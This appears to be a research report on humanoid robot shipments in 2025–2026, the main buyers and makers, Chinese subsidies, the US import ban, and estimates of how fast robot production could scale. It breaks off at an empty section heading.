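Digit's contract with GXO shows that a two-legged robot can do one useful job for years at a site its maker doesn't own. It is weak evidence that Digit could do other jobs, because Agility and GXO chose the job to suit the robot. The pilot at AGCO should be more informative, because sorting and stacking metal parts is different enough from moving totes to show how much work Agility has to do for each new task.

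NEO's orders are not evidence of capability, since customers placed them before they had a robot. Even deliveries would prove little, because with enough operators 1X could ship a robot that did nothing by itself. Better evidence would be the weekly operator hours per robot, alongside the number of chores done. If operator hours fall while the number of chores holds steady, NEO is learning, but if both fall, its owners have probably stopped using it.

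## Who bought humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Chinese customers received about 78% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Most of the robots went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data-collection centres. Chinese makers shipped 95% of the total, and American companies such as Agility and 1X account for very little of the market.

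### Why the counts disagree

Nobody keeps an official count of humanoids, and estimates for 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 20,000. The lowest is from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, as reported in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The highest is from Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Omdia (reported by TechNode, 2026), IDC (in CGTN's *IDC report*, 2026) and the Swiss bank UBS (in Wallstreetcn's *UBS*, 2026) give estimates in between. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) and Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) both estimate 16,000.

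TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's count for the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint Research (2026) gives its own count for the same period. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count. The table separates the two largest makers from the rest, using each firm's totals or market shares.

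| Period | Count by | Robots | AGIBOT and Unitree | All other makers | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | About 7,000 | – | – | Sales for industry and professional services |
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 | 9,400 | 3,600 | Shipments, estimated by early January |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | About 16,000 | – | – | Production |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | About 16,000 | 9,400 | 6,600 | Installations |
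| 2025 | IDC | About 18,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Shipments |
| 2025 | UBS | 18,600 | 10,000 | 8,600 | Shipments |
| 2025 | Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 | Production |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 14,300 | 4,800 | Shipments |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 16,700 | 5,300 | Shipments |
| January–June 2026 | IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 13,600 | 11,400 | Shipments |
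| July–September 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 16,000 | 8,800 | 7,200 | Shipments |

The research firms roughly agree in their 2025 counts for AGIBOT and Unitree and disagree mostly about other makers. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted fewer robots from these two leaders than the other firms did, but its total is still the highest because it counted more than twice as many from smaller makers as they did.

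Estimates of 2025 shipments differ partly because they were made at different times. Omdia put Unitree's shipments at 4,200, but Unitree later reported 5,511 in its prospectus. Using Unitree's figure would raise Omdia's total to about 14,300.

Robots that makers keep for themselves also cause confusion. Counterpoint gave Tesla almost 5% of the 2025 total, or nearly 800 robots. Omdia's market shares, printed in Robotics and Automation News (2026), give Tesla 1%, or about 130. Tesla had no outside customers, so Counterpoint and Omdia must both have counted robots it built for its own use, and they clearly used different rules for which ones to count.

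Small, cheap robots can also change the total. The Chinese company Noetix sells Bumi, a humanoid for entertainment and companionship, for less than $1,600. According to CNMRA, a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 1,000 robots from Noetix in 2025. The alliance also counted more than 2,000 from Leju, maker of the Kuavo robots described earlier, while Counterpoint's share for Leju works out to about 800.

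Several of the counts include wheeled humanoids, and the IFR doesn't require legs either, so wheels matter less to the totals than one might expect. The IFR's total is low because it leaves out consumer, military and medical robots and counts a humanoid only if it works autonomously in a place designed for people. A robot that moves only under remote control would presumably not count.

One estimate is far above the others. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 shipments by Chinese makers in the first half of 2026. That is nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide figure and more than Counterpoint counted in nine months. Unless the group explains what it included, the lower counts are safer to use.

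In December, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* ended with an even larger number, saying that Toyota would introduce 400,000 humanoids at its factories in September. Toyota does not appear to have announced this, and 400,000 would be ten times as many robots as all makers shipped in the first nine months of the year.

### What the buyers do with them

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global give almost opposite accounts of who received the robots in the first half of 2026. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, 19% to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. According to Smart Analytics Global, more than 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications". Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* adds that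 Smart Analytics Global sees factories and logistics companies as the main source of demand.

Some of the conflict probably comes from different definitions. Counterpoint classes a robot hired to dance at a trade fair as entertainment, but Smart Analytics Global might class it as a commercial application. Smart Analytics Global's own figures also make it likely that its definition is broad. Unitree accounted for 31% of the shipments it counted, and it says research, education and performances make up a meaningful portion of Unitree's business. If that portion were half, almost 80% of all the other makers' robots would have to be industrial or commercial to bring the total to 70%. That is hard to believe if performances don't count as commercial, because one of AGIBOT's main products is a small robot popular with companies that rent out robot performers.

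Separate counts from IDC and Counterpoint both suggest that around 8,000 humanoids went to something like ordinary work in six months. According to Koetsier, IDC estimates that 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, which leaves about 7,700 robots for everything else. Counterpoint's shares imply that about 8,100 went to services, manufacturing and logistics, including about 4,000 to factories and warehouses.

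Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the robots produced in 2025, or some 2,000, went into real-world applications, up from dozens in 2024. Most of the projects were small trials that depended on subsidies, investors or companies in the same supply chain.

Humanoids in factories may not be doing much work, though. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said in December 2026, according to ITHome, that manufacturing and logistics projects were still proofs of concept and that he expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Counterpoint had forecast in January that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, which is about four times their share of roughly 18% in the first half of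 2026.

IDC's prices are another hint that the mix is changing. Koetsier reports that the average price fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. But IDC's figures for all of 2025 imply an average of about $20,000 in the second half, so the price has since risen by about 50%. Buyers may be choosing larger, more capable robots, although IDC could also have revised its earlier figures.

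Customers who buy humanoid robots for data collection mainly want to make later robots better. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) attributes 22% of 2025 sales revenue to these purchases, second only to entertainment at 26%. They make sense only if somebody eventually uses the data to build a useful robot. Demand could fall if videos of people, like those Figure collects, replace much of the data that operators now record with robots.

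Phyllis Wang, an analyst at UBS, proposes repeat orders from industrial customers as a better measure than shipments, since they would suggest that the first robots were useful (Zhang, *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*).

### AGIBOT's stages, parks and production lines

AGIBOT, founded in Shanghai in February 2023, is the largest humanoid maker by most counts. Koetsier reports in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* that the company took two years to ship its first 1,000 robots and another year to reach 5,000, then shipped 5,000 more in 90 days. Shipments have not kept accelerating, averaging about 4,850 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 and totaling about 4,600 in the third quarter, by Counterpoint's figures.

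Only 1,300 of the 5,200 AGIBOT robots that IDC counted in 2025 were full-size. The company's smaller X2 model is popular in China's rental market, where companies hire robots for events instead of buying them. AGIBOT has also invested in a rental platform. Any robots it delivers to such a platform could count as shipments before anybody hires them.

Demand is growing fastest at places like the Chimelong theme parks. AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots there by the end of 2026, ITHome reports. Greeting and guiding visitors is a sensible early job because mistakes do little harm. Visitors may even enjoy it when a robot misses a question or waves at the wrong moment, but a robot that drops a part in a factory can hold up the production line.

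AGIBOT also has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car components. The robots load and unload machines and do some assembly work.

### UBTech and the half-speed worker

UBTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, is best known for putting its Walker S humanoids in car factories. *Embodied AI*, a study by the German China-research institute MERICS, describes trials at electric-car plants in which the robots inspect quality, sort materials and assemble simple components. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

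At current prices, that speed is a serious problem. MERICS cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate that a humanoid must cost no more than 160,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 a year. Industrial humanoids in China cost an average of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. At half speed, a robot on one shift would save only 40,000 yuan a year, so its price would have to fall to 80,000 to pay for itself in the same time. Working two shifts at half speed, a 300,000-yuan robot would take almost four years to pay for itself, not counting maintenance.

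UBTech's shipments have risen sharply. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that the company shipped about 970 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and 3,200 in the third quarter. That increase accounts for more than half of the third-quarter rise in worldwide shipments over the previous quarterly average. A new range of lifelike robots, which UBTech sells for reception desks, tours and exhibitions, contributed to the growth.

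UBTech, the company most associated with factories, grew partly by selling robots that talk to visitors. It has also raised its 2026 target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It shipped about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months, so it will need a strong final quarter to reach that target, especially if many of those were reception robots.

### State support and the risk of a glut

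China's national and local governments support both the makers and the buyers of humanoid robots. MERICS describes a national venture fund and three regional funds that plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and other new technologies over 20 years. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or give discounts on humanoids. Public training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei help start-ups collect data. Robots are also among the priorities of the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

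Interact Analysis considers government support the main reason China's humanoid makers and home market expanded rapidly in 2025. Subsidies can pay for a young industry's early mistakes, and the factories and suppliers remain useful afterwards. But subsidies also make it harder to tell whether a customer thinks a robot is worth its price. Even with a 30% discount, a 300,000-yuan humanoid would cost 210,000 yuan, still well above the price at which a robot that works as fast as a person would pay for itself in two years.

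State-owned companies can create demand more directly. In April 2026 State Grid, China's main electricity network operator, announced plans to buy about 8,500 robots, including 500 humanoids for work on live power lines, at about 5 million yuan each, according to Zhang. That price would be too high for warehouse work, but on a live line a robot could keep a worker away from lethal voltage. The 500 humanoids would cost 2.5 billion yuan. Zhang gives 25 billion, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point.

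China's economic planning agency counts about 150 Chinese humanoid makers, and one of its officials has warned that such a crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. IDC counted about 11,400 robots shipped in the first half of 2026 by makers other than AGIBOT and Unitree. Split among 148 companies, that would be an average of fewer than 80 each.

Investment in humanoid companies was also nearly 12 times sales in 2025. The companies raised $5.2 billion worldwide, according to Wang, while IDC puts sales at about $440 million. Many makers will probably fail or merge if investors lose patience. That might not slow the technology much, since the leaders already account for most shipments and could hire the failed companies' engineers.

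### The American import ban

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced mobile robots to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. New models on the list generally cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government cited several known weaknesses, including one that let researchers take control of Unitree's G1 and H1 over Bluetooth and spread the attack to nearby robots.

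Under the rule, shops can still sell models that were already authorised, and makers can issue security and compatibility updates for them until at least January 2029. An American laboratory can therefore keep buying the current G1, but probably not its successor. The Department of War can approve exceptions.

The ban should have little immediate effect on worldwide shipments, but the effect will grow as the models that are still legal become outdated. CNMRA's figures suggest that Chinese makers exported about 30% of their humanoids in 2025 and sent 30% of those exports to North America. That comes to about 9% of their output, or 1,800 robots, and many of the buyers could have chosen models that are still legal.

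The rule could also apply to American makers. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as domestic only if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. An Optimus built in Fremont would not count as domestic if imported parts made up 35% of that cost, and Tesla still depends on Chinese suppliers. The ban may protect American companies from cheap competitors while making their own robots more expensive to build.

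### How the forecasts did

Two forecasts for 2025 were within the range of most later counts. *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector* (2025) gives the bank's June forecast of 15,000 robots, and IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* gives Bank of America's forecast of 18,000.

Forecasts for 2026 varied much more. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank raised its forecast for China from 14,000 to 50,000 in about six months. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecast 90,000, and TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese output would almost double.

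Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and the table uses that figure.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for 2026 | Result on Counterpoint's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Start of the year | 14,000 in China | Far too low |
| Morgan Stanley | January | 28,000 in China | Too low |
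| UBS | February | 30,000, or 40,000 in a good year | Shipments passed 30,000 by September |
| Bank of America | March | 90,000 | Would need 52,000 in the fourth quarter |
| TrendForce | April | 94% growth in Chinese output | Too low, since world shipments should more than triple |
| Morgan Stanley | June | 50,000 in China | Close |
| Counterpoint | August | Over 50,000 | On course |
| Smart Analytics Global | August | Almost 60,000 | Slightly high |

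The last three forecasters deserve less credit because they could already see much of the year's growth. Morgan Stanley's final figure also depends on whether "China" meant Chinese makers or Chinese customers. Chinese makers might ship about 52,000 of the 54,000 robots, but Chinese customers would receive only 42,000 to 46,000.

UBS's forecast seems to have been too low, although Wang was right that few humanoids were doing industrial work. She considered the robots themselves a bigger obstacle than the supply of parts. But shipments could grow before that problem was solved, because customers bought robots for parks, reception desks and data centres, even though those robots would not have been good enough for a factory.

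Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks out of reach except by the Chinese industry group's count, which had already passed 40,000 by June. Forecasters who don't specify which count they are using can later defend almost any number by choosing the count that fits it best.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 shipments in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecast 510,000, and IDC had raised that to 750,000 by the end of September. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Shipments would have to grow from 54,000 in 2026 by about 75% a year to reach the lowest forecast and by almost 120% a year to reach the highest. Both rates are well below the growth in 2026, but the market was tiny then.

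Interact Analysis is more cautious because it counts only robots for real-world applications. It expects large-scale commercial use to begin after 2032 and shipments of these robots to pass 700,000 in 2035. The higher forecasts also include robots for shows and research, so they and Interact Analysis's forecast could both be right, but only if hundreds of thousands of robots a year went to buyers who don't use them for ordinary work.

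Forecasts for 2050 are even further apart. UBS expects 300 million humanoids in use and sales of 86 million a year (Zhang, 2025, *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says*). Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion in use, according to IEEE Spectrum, and Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060. Estimates of the market in 2050 range from UBS's $1.4–1.7 trillion to RBC Capital Markets' $9 trillion (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*).

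These numbers depend more on assumed growth rates than on facts about robots. Sales would have to grow 41% a year to go from 15,000 in 2025 to 86 million in 2050. If they grew at exactly that rate and no robot wore out, about 294 million robots would be in use in 2050, almost the same as UBS's 300 million. If sales grew 35% a year, they would reach only about 27 million in 2050.

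## How fast production could grow once robots are capable

Extending a growth rate to 2050 does not show whether anyone could build that many robots. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière examined for Epoch AI how many humanoids the world's factories could make if the robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited. They looked at how fast output of other complicated goods had grown in emergencies, then worked out which parts and buildings would run short. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion, without help from superhuman AI or the robots themselves.

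### The trend so far

Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Extended to 2031, that trend gives about 75 million humanoids a year. They distrust this projection because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so current sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that can work. They put more weight on the trend for robot dogs, which already do inspection and security work. Makers built about 81,000 robot dogs in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

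Humanoid output in 2026 has fallen a little short of the trend of doubling every six months, which would have taken it from 16,000 robots in 2025 to 64,000. On Counterpoint's count, which also starts from 16,000, shipments are heading for about 54,000, a doubling time of just under seven months. Growth may also be slowing. First-half shipments were nearly four times those of a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), which matches the six-month trend. But shipments then rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

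PrimeBOT, a Chinese company whose personal robots start at about $3,000, built its second 5,000 robots in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that rate it would make 130,000 a year, more than twice the total Counterpoint considers likely for all makers in 2026. But we can infer little from this about how quickly factories could produce full-size robots able to do heavy work for years.

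### What sudden demand has done before

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after several shocks. The last column of the table divides one by the other.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
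| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. To apply it to humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when demand surges. That starting point still looks reasonable. Production ran at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months from there would bring it to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

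A nine-month doubling time multiplies output by about 2.5 a year. With the acceleration, the multiple becomes 3.5 to 5.5, so three years of growth would give:

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million robots a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million robots a year

Denain and Rivière's own range is 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

This calculation assumes that the faster growth lasts for three years, but wartime growth was less steady. American factories built 365 tanks in 1940, 4,021 in 1941 and 26,608 in 1942. Output then rose by only 40% in 1943 and fell by almost half in 1944, once the army needed fewer. Wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, whereas a robot boom would depend on profit. But the profit from replacing manual labour could be larger than anything in the table.

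The drone figure looks low beside Ukraine's own output. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, with 7 million planned for 2026. The world figure presumably includes the large civilian market, which masks the wartime surge. Ukraine's output nearly tripled in 2024, but its growth then slowed to 75 to 80% a year, counting the 2026 plan. Ukraine began making drones in small workshops, and they need no purpose-built factory. A humanoid has dozens of precise joints, so in this respect it is more like a tank.

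### Which parts would run short

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not hold humanoids back. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are the tightest constraint. Planetary reducers go into heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones are common in elbows, and compact strain-wave reducers fit wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

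3 million planetary reducers / 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution joint-position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

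These ceilings assume that every part goes into a humanoid, although industrial robot arms and other machines need them too. Even so, the ceiling of 500,000 is about nine times likely shipments in 2026. If shipments doubled every nine months and reducer output did not grow, humanoid makers would reach that ceiling in late 2028.

The supply of strain-wave reducers may limit humanoid production more than total output suggests. Denain and Rivière put world output at 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids at 12 each. But Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts Chinese shipments of these reducers for robots at only 1.4 million in 2025, enough for about 117,000 humanoids. The two figures cover different markets, but the gap suggests that far fewer than 12 million may be suitable for robots.

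Complicated hands would lower the production ceilings further. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands like those on Optimus could triple the number of reducers in a robot. They write that Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, but McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 50 in the hands and 28 in the body, apparently meaning 50 across both hands. McKinsey's count fits the tripling estimate better. Robots for warehouses and light factory work could avoid the problem by using simple grippers.

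Parts suppliers can expand production. In the Chinese forecast, shipments of strain-wave reducers for robots rise to 20.7 million by 2030, enough for 1.7 million humanoids if no other robots used them. EYOU, a Shanghai company that sells complete joints, shipped 95,000 of them in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). At 28 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 36,000 humanoids. Starting in 2027, the German parts maker Schaeffler plans to make strain-wave reducers by pressing them into shape in seconds instead of cutting them from solid metal. Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo* (2026) reports that this lowers production costs by 25%.

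McKinsey worries more about strain-wave reducers and roller screws than about planetary reducers, because it considers how hard it is to scale up production of each part as well as how many the world makes now. Strain-wave reducers need dedicated machines, precise measuring equipment and long testing before a customer accepts them. Suppliers won't pay for these without predictable orders for several years, which robot makers can't yet promise. A surge in demand would therefore do little to increase the supply of gears until suppliers expected it to last.

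### Floor space and factories

For floor space, Denain and Rivière start from Agility's factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it would really manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. Then:

10 million robots / 0.09 per square foot ≈ 110 million square feet

That floor space equals about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The figure of 10 million robots a year also depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. Its factory makes only an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year, and at 500 the same floor space would yield about 800,000. The similarity to car factories is a better reason to believe the 10 million figure.

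Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take 40,000 construction workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000 people. At the staffing ratio Agility planned for its own factory, 500 people for 70,000 square feet, running them would take nearly 800,000. Large factories should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 would be manageable for an industry that had become so profitable.

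Construction time limits production more than factory space does. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an old one can be much faster. Ford refitted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Kentucky for electric cars in 8 to 10 months. At 0.09 robots per square foot per year, a plant that size could make 270,000 humanoids a year, so 37 such conversions could produce about 10 million. Once a line is built, the manufacturer still has to find its faulty parts, as Tesla is doing at Fremont.

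If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

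The lower range is cautious because, even without a surge, production of 200,000 robots a year would reach 3.2 million in three years if it doubled every nine months. Reaching 5 to 10 million would require doubling every six to eight months, which means sustaining about the 2026 pace at a hundred times the volume. It would also require 10 to 20 times as many planetary reducers. That seems possible because making them requires no clean room and many Chinese firms are competing to do it, but only if those firms start investing almost as soon as demand appears.

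### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, written in January 2025, arrives at a figure a hundred times higher. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If car factories produced half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

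Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that reaching that number might take less than five years, since carmakers switched to making tanks and planes within a few years in the Second World War. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and adds that it could take much longer.

Based on floor space, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. This assumes that car factories make 0.1 cars per square foot and robot factories 0.09 robots. The true number may lie between the two estimates, because a mature factory could probably fit more small machines into the same space. But weight is a poor measure of the work involved. In the forum discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, readers objected that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car and needs more machine time per kilogram. Todd agreed that he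 should have allowed a factor of two for this. Car factories also don't make precision reducers, and building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual output.

The five-year schedule is even less likely. Going from 54,000 robots in 2026 to a billion in 2031 would require sevenfold growth every year. American tank production grew about that fast for two years from a tiny base, then levelled off. In the discussion, Todd conceded that wartime industry had not sustained the growth his estimate required.

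Todd's argument about cost holds up better. He assumes cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would take a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. At the learning rates estimated earlier from Unitree's sales, the same increase would take it to about $16,000 (at the 17% rate for robot dogs) or $48,000 (at the 7% rate for humanoids). Todd then suggests an eventual cost of about $2,000, because a humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car. That seems too optimistic, because McKinsey attributes 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts to actuators, which are expensive because of their precision rather than their weight.

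A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour, and Todd allows roughly the same again for maintenance. One reader thought this far too low, comparing the robot to a car driven 20 hours a day, which would cover about a million miles in three years. By that comparison, yearly maintenance could cost 220% of the robot's price, or $2.50 an hour, bringing the total to about $3 an hour, excluding computing. Robots would still be in demand at that cost, because it is a small fraction of the $26 an hour used earlier for an American warehouse worker.

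Computing could matter more at first. The Robocurve test described earlier cost around $190 an hour. If computing costs fell by two-thirds each year, as Todd assumes, they would take almost five years to drop to $1 an hour.

Durability affects the number of robots in use as well as their cost. Factories making 10 million robots a year could keep about 10 million in use if each lasted one year, or 50 million if each lasted five. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how close robot bodies are to lasting long enough. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks software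 limits humanoids more than their bodies do. If so, factories may already be making many usable robots when the software arrives. Lee accepts that growth becomes predictable once good robots are in production, but doubts that today's robots are good enough for that growth to have begun.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that capable robots would help make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, examines what would happen if they did.

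The note predicts that AI will transform human labour first, by watching workers through wearable cameras and microphones, advising them as they work, and planning whole factories. It multiplies a doubling of output per worker by a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs, for a total gain of about tenfold. This probably counts some gains twice, because well-run firms get part of their advantage from productive workers. Extra workers also cannot add much output in a reducer factory whose grinding machines are already busy.

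Robots would then take over the physical work, and the number of robots could compound. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways:

- **Factories.** American manufacturing produces about $0.48 of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and machines, so it could replace them all in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could raise productivity two to four times, which would bring this down to a year or less.
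- **Robots.** A robot that works three times as many hours as a person, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work a year at a wage of $40,000. It would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers might halve it again.

After that, growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. From learning curves in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three six months each, and so on, the total time would be:

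3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

In those six years the number of robots would become infinite, so the pattern has to break down at some point. Forethought draws a comparison with fruit flies and rats to suggest that doubling times might eventually reach days or weeks. This comparison is about what is physically possible and has little bearing on the first few years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides better evidence for the yearly doubling. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each one owns. If machines did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made, capital would grow at a rate g and double every ln 2 / g years. Binder's central estimate of g is 0.56 a year, which gives a doubling time of 15 months. Running all equipment around the clock would raise g to 0.79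 and cut the doubling time to under 11 months. Robots make up so little of the total that even if they and the computing they need were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would rise only to about two years.

Today's economy could not grow like that right away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder finds that energy output, the slowest essential sector to grow, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million after about four years. Binder considers this broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimate.

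The theory of an industrial explosion and Epoch AI's count of reducers therefore give similar numbers for the first few years, and Todd's figure of a billion is the outlier. Binder also tested scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines, which saved a few months at most because most of them are already used to make things people need. That test measured energy output, not robot production, so it does not rule out a large conversion of car factories.

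| | Epoch AI | Todd | Forethought and Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | People | Mostly people | Robots under AI direction |
| Source of new capacity | New and converted factories | Car factories | Earlier output, reinvested |
| Result | 5–10 million robots a year after three years | A billion a year after about five | Doubling about yearly, then faster |
| Premise most open to doubt | Suppliers invest as soon as demand appears | A kilogram of robot is as easy to make as two of car | Robots can do nearly every job in the supply chain |

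Robot workers would do little to speed up production at first, because factories could still hire enough people. If making 10 million robots a year takes between 40,000 and 800,000 factory workers, using robots for that work would mainly save wages and fill night shifts. At a billion robots a year, the same ratios give 4 to 80 million workers, not counting those in mines, power stations and parts factories. At that scale, a labour shortage could stop growth, and robot workers could end the shortage.

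Robots might not have to do every job. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. But Lee pointed out in the conversation with Cotra that these leftover tasks would be scattered. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be in Chile for the last 1%. This problem seems more serious in the early years, when robots would break down in unexpected ways, than in a mature industry that could send people where it needed them.

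### Materials, regulation and AI managers

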